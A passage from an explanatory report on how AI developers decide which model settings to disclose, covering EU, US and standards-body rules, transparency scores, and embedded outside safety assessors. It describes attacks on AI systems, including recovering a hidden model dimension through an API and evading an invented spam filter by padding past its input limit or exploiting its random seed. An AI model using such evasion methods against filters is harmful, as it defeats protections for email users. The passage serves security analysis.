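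ATLAS's advice is about public release, so it doesn't conflict with the EU's documentation rules for regulators. A company could follow it closely and still complete the whole Model Documentation Form. The advice does conflict with publishing methods so that anyone can check them.

The European standards body ETSI tries to combine documentation with secrecy. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) requires developers to document their system's design and keep an audit trail. ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers share the documentation with the organisations that run the system. The documentation should include security-relevant information, such as the sources of the training data and the system's limitations, guardrails and possible failures.

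None of these provisions names hyperparameters, but ETSI recommends logging changes to system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model) and to other "model configuration" that affects how the system works. That configuration could include temperature or a filter's threshold. Developers can choose whether to show the log to operators and users.

ETSI also recommends checking that a model's outputs don't let customers reverse engineer its non-public aspects. OpenAI's interface would have failed this check when it still let customers work out a model's hidden dimension. The check helps developers find out whether the settings they withhold are actually secret. If customers can recover a setting cheaply, the developer can either change the interface or stop relying on that setting's secrecy for protection.

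### Who receives what

The table compares what each law, standard or guide covers, who receives the information and what a developer may hold back.

| Instrument | Relevant information | Recipient | Permitted withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Annex XI | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods and key design choices | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Details the authorities don't need; most open models are exempt |
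| EU AI Act, Annex XII | Architecture, number of parameters and maximum input size | Customers who build on the model | Trade secrets and confidential business information; most open models are exempt |
| EU AI Act, Annex IV (from December 2027) | Key design choices and classification choices for high-risk systems | Authorities | Details the authorities don't need |
| SB 53 | Uses, restrictions and risk assessments, but no hyperparameters | The public | Redactions for trade secrets, security, public safety or legal reasons, with an explanation where possible |
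| NIST draft (Amironesei and Dunietz) | Architecture and hyperparameters, both optional | The public | Any hyperparameter |
| G7 guidance | Architecture, training methods and security measures | Whoever the developer shares the list with | Any item, since the guidance is voluntary |
| SPDX | Hyperparameters and some decision thresholds, both optional | Whoever the developer shares the file with | Any hyperparameter |
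| ETSI | System design, limitations, guardrails and possible failures | Organisations that run the system | Any of it, since passing it on is only a recommendation |
| OWASP and ATLAS | No required disclosures | – | Both encourage withholding technical details that could help attackers |

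## How do developers decide what to disclose?

The law leaves most decisions about publishing hyperparameters to developers. Some of the largest have become more secretive since 2022, and they rarely explain their reason for withholding a particular setting.

### GPT-4 and PaLM 2

Google published the design of PaLM, its April 2022 language model, even though the model was closed and outsiders could use it only through Google's interface. *Transformer models* (2023), a catalogue of language models, lists PaLM's 540 billion parameters, 780 billion training tokens, activation function and type of attention. When Google introduced PaLM 2 in May 2023, it withheld the new model's size and architectural details. PaLM 2 was also closed, so Google had changed what it published but not who could download the model.

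OpenAI had made a similar choice two months earlier. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described GPT-4 as a transformer trained to predict the next token and then adjusted using human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size and the rest of its architecture, along with the hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4".

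OpenAI's two reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, competition and safety, don't apply equally to every detail. The number of parameters would help a rival estimate how much GPT-4 cost to run. The learning rate would help much less, because a rival can predict a good one from a formula. "Safety implications" could mean that the details would help someone attack GPT-4, or that they would help someone build a similar model and misuse it, which had been OpenAI's worry about GPT-2. A measurement of attacks on GPT-4 would be relevant only to the first worry.

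OpenAI also planned to give more technical details to outside advisers, who would help it weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. Sharing more with selected outsiders than with the public has since become an important part of how AI companies handle disclosure.

### What companies publish now

The broadest comparison of companies' practices is an annual index from researchers at Stanford and other universities. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure. The researchers ask companies to report on their own practices, score the answers and then discuss the results with the companies. They had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including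 Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* shows that a vague disclosure can score zero on the index. OpenAI said the training data for its o3 and o4-mini models came from the public internet, outside partners, users, and human trainers and researchers, and it got zero for that indicator.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM came top with 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Part of the fall comes from changes in the index, because Wan and colleagues rewrote the indicators and added companies that they had never scored before, such as Alibaba and xAI. Most of the companies that they had scored in both years also did worse, though by very different amounts:

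| Company | Change in score, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | −2 |
| Anthropic | −5 |
| Google | −6 |
| OpenAI | −14 |
| Meta | −29 |
| Mistral | −37 |

New indicators could easily account for a drop of two to six points, but they are a less convincing explanation for Meta, which lost half its score, or Mistral, which lost more than two-thirds. Some companies also stopped disclosing certain information. In 2024, AI21 Labs, one of the three most open companies in the index, published how much computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

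The index is a poor guide to hyperparameter disclosure, because a company could publish every learning rate it had used and hardly change its score. Of the index's 34 indicators for the resources and methods that go into building a model, 20 concern data and nine concern computing power, which leaves five for everything else.

Companies that release their models' weights aren't always more open about other details. In Wan and colleagues' transparency scores, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. The scores for the middle group imply an average of about 40 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagship models are closed. Outsiders can learn a downloadable model's architecture, but they can't assume that its developer has explained how it trained the model. Yandex did publish the learning rate and batch size for every stage of training its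 80-billion-parameter model, and the developers of OLMo publish their code and data as well.

A company may also score low without considering the information dangerous. Wan and colleagues found that companies which wrote their own reports and engaged more with the researchers scored considerably higher, and they conclude that scores mostly reflect how much a company prioritizes transparency. Many settings may be private because nobody at the company took the time to document them.

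### Telling selected outsiders

A developer can let outsiders examine private information and publish only their conclusions. For example, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates the risks of advanced AI, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR interviewed staff and saw measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning (training by reward), the computing power used for each, and test scores for unreleased models.

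METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

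Under the agreement, METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted something and whether any finding depended on it. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, which is much better than not knowing that anything was omitted. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR's honesty can't check whether another expert would have interpreted it differently.

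Anthropic keeps two versions of some documents as well. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) assesses the public version of the company's August risk report, but METR also had a private version. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and each company approved which of its non-public information could go into a single public report.

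A committee of British MPs asked Anthropic for the unredacted METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December because the information was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that a good reason not to publish something doesn't rule out showing it to a committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

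Byrne's distinction is sound. If the worry is that rivals would read the report, the risk of giving it to a committee depends on how likely the committee is to leak it to them. Anthropic could reasonably ask who would read the copy and where the committee would keep it, but its letter of 4 December didn't discuss those risks.

OpenAI began a similar scheme in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. They will work inside the company, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's list of what assessors may see if their work requires it, which includes source code, training data and technical documentation. This material could easily include hyperparameters.

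Two of the assessors have published their terms in some detail:

- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has a six-week pilot. In Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it explains that OpenAI sees its report before publication and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.
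- Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, has six people at OpenAI for four months. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI may ask it to redact evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

Apollo Research and Transluce can both tell the public how the restrictions affected their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the pilot. Transluce will also list the access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it.

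Critics object mainly to how little the assessors can see. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Employees' conversations help assessors notice what they have missed. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for such assessments yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

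A delay can be easier to justify than a redaction. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. Waiting makes sense if an assessor finds a way round a filter, because publication does less harm once OpenAI has fixed the filter. Delaying publication of a learning rate would not help, because it stays the same for as long as the model is in use.

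### Telling the reasons apart

Developers give four main kinds of reason for withholding technical details, and each calls for different evidence.

| Reason | What the developer fears | Evidence an outsider would need |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | A rival builds a better or cheaper model | How much the setting improves a model compared with a sensible default |
| Security | Someone attacks the developer's model | Attack success with and without the setting, at equal cost |
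| Safety | Someone builds another dangerous model, or companies advance faster than they can manage the risks | How much time or money the setting saves, and what harm the resulting model could do |
| Legal | Publication breaks a law or contract, or helps someone sue | The relevant law or contract term, or a confidential explanation of the legal risk |

Anthropic's explanation for the METR redactions fits two of the table's rows. Helping other developers catch up would hurt Anthropic commercially. It could also be a safety problem, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to slow the pace of development. The explanation isn't a security reason in the table's sense, because nobody would use the evidence to fool Claude or find out what is in its training data, so an experiment on attacks couldn't show whether the redactions were justified.

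The commercial and safety reasons for withholding information usually lead to the same behaviour towards rivals, so they are hard to separate. They differ for valuable information that wouldn't speed up anyone's research, such as how much a company earns from each customer, and for methods that make models safer without making them more capable. A company that withholds such a method from its rivals has a commercial reason, even if it says the reason is safety.

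Developers are more likely to have a legal reason to withhold details of their training data than to withhold a learning rate. Wan and colleagues mention continuing copyright lawsuits, including one that Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. Developers facing such lawsuits have a motive to describe their datasets vaguely, although few would say so publicly. If a developer gives a legal reason for withholding a batch size, outsiders should expect it to name the specific contract or law.

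A company's actions can help test its stated reason for withholding a number, but they may not show whether that reason is the real one. OpenAI asked researchers to withhold the hidden dimension of gpt-3.5-turbo and made the method for finding it harder to use. Both steps would make equal sense if OpenAI feared attacks or if it didn't want rivals to estimate its costs. A company would be harder to believe if it cited security but left the number easy to recover.

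Embedded assessors could provide better evidence about security without publishing any settings. Two teams would attack the same model with the same budget, but only one would be given the withheld settings. The assessors would publish only the difference between the teams' results. A result such as "2 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1" gives a rival almost nothing to copy. Under Transluce's terms, the model would have to be a released one. None of the four assignments OpenAI has announced includes a test like this.

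### A way to decide

A developer can turn these questions into a procedure. The order matters, because starting with "should we publish our training details?" groups together settings that may need different answers.

1. **List each setting separately.** Include inference and defence settings, and write down how precise the proposed disclosure would be. "A transformer" and the name of a downloadable base model are both answers to a question about architecture, but they are worth very different amounts to an attacker.
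2. **Ask who needs it and for what.** Someone repeating the training needs the learning rate. A customer needs to know when the product will fail. If nobody outside the company can use a setting, there is little reason to publish it even if the danger is tiny.
3. **Measure the attacker's gain.** Do this for each kind of attack that matters, and let the uninformed attacker guess defaults and try several surrogates.
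4. **Check whether attackers can recover it, and whether the developer can change it after a leak.** A setting that costs $10 to recover isn't much of a secret. One that the developer can replace in seconds may be worth keeping secret, because a leak does only temporary damage.
5. **Choose the recipient, the precision and the timing.** The choice isn't only between publishing an exact number today and hiding it for ever. A developer can publish a range, give the exact value to a regulator, or wait until it has replaced the model.

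The developer should test everything it plans to publish as a set, because settings that are harmless separately can help an attacker when combined. A training seed, for example, is useful to an attacker only with the rest of the training recipe.

For the third step, a developer can estimate the harm with a simple multiplication:

expected extra successes = number of attempts × gain × probability that attackers learn the setting

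If the developer publishes a piece of information, the probability that attackers can get it is 1. If the developer discloses it confidentially, the probability is the chance of a leak, which the developer has to guess. Some successful attacks also do much more harm than others, so an extra advertisement in someone's inbox shouldn't count the same as an extra email that steals a password.

The test is the weakest part of the procedure. An unskilled testing team might find no use for a setting that a better attacker would exploit, and the developer can't take the setting back once it is public. This is a reason to repeat the test with outside attackers before publishing any setting they could plausibly use. Testing a large language model is also expensive, since a proper test of training settings may require training many more models. The developer could test smaller models instead, but would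 then have to assume that the results also apply to the large one.

### An email filter with six settings

Consider a company that filters email for 200 businesses. The company and all its figures are invented, as an illustration of the procedure.

The company built its spam filter by training a downloadable language model on its customers' emails. It runs ten slightly different versions of the filter and picks one at random to check each email. The filter reads the first 2,000 words and blocks any email that scores 0.9 or higher. Spammers with a mailbox at a customer's business can see whether a test email arrives, but not its score.

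The company's testers pose as spammers, using 1,000 test emails. Without knowing any of the settings, they write spam that fools three of the ten versions, so 30 out of 100 emails get through. They then repeat the attack with each setting in turn.

| Setting | Who needs it | Attacker's gain | Can attackers find it anyway? | Can the company change it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Researchers need the family; customers tracking flaws need the exact base model | 1 point for the family, 8 for the exact model | The family, probably; the exact model, with difficulty | Only by retraining | Publish the family; tell customers the exact model in confidence |
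| Learning rate | Researchers repeating the training | 0 points | Only roughly | Only by retraining | Publish |
| Batch size | Researchers repeating the training | 0 points | Only roughly | Only by retraining | Publish |
| Input length limit | Customers who receive long emails | 0 points, but it saves 14 test emails | Yes | Yes, but a higher limit slows the filter | Tell customers first, then publish |
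| Blocking threshold | Customers choosing between missed spam and lost email | 0 points | They don't need the number | Yes, but the filter's mistakes change too | Tell customers; don't show senders the scores |
| Random seed | Nobody outside the company | 70 points | No, if it is long and random | Yes, in seconds | Keep secret and replace regularly |

The hardest decision is whether to disclose the exact base model. If spammers use the best attack on a million emails a month, publishing the model's name would let another 80,000 through. If the company tells only its customers, and there is a 5% chance that one of them leaks the name, the expected increase is 4,000 emails a month. In return, customers who hear about a flaw in that base model can tell at once that their filter may have it. A company that expects the name to leak within weeks would have to treat telling customers as equivalent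 to publishing it. Once the company moves to a different base model, it can publish the old name at little risk.

The learning rate and batch size could still matter to someone trying to find out whether a particular email was in the training data. In tests by Pradhan and colleagues, knowing these settings mainly reduced the amount of computing the attacker needed, and the attack required the model's confidence scores. This filter doesn't show its scores. The company would need to repeat its assessment before adding scores to email headers, because it couldn't withdraw the settings it had already published.

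The length limit is a severe weakness, but publishing it doesn't make attacks more likely to succeed. A spammer can put a malicious link after 2,000 words of harmless text, where the filter won't read it. They can find the limit by sending a link that the filter always blocks, varying the amount of text before it, and halving the range each time. Fourteen test emails are enough for any limit up to about 16,000 words. Nearly every email of this kind then gets through, whether or not the company has published the number.

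Keeping the limit secret would hurt only the customers, who need a second check for long emails. The company should tell them about it first and give them a few weeks to add the check. It can then publish the limit for researchers and future customers.

How the company should disclose the threshold depends on the reader. Customers can use the threshold to decide how much genuine email they are willing to lose. A business that sends newsletters can't do much with "0.9" if it never sees a score, so plain advice on what gets newsletters blocked and a way to appeal would help it more. If the company also showed senders their scores, spammers could see which changes brought an email closer to delivery. When the testers tried this, 55 out of 100 spam emails got through instead of 30, and nearly all of the increase came from showing the scores.

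The company can publish that it chooses among ten versions at random while keeping the seed secret. Outside testers would then know what they are attacking and could run their own copy with a made-up seed. As with the randomly cropped images, someone with the real seed could wait for a version that the spam fools, which would raise the success rate from 30% to 100%.
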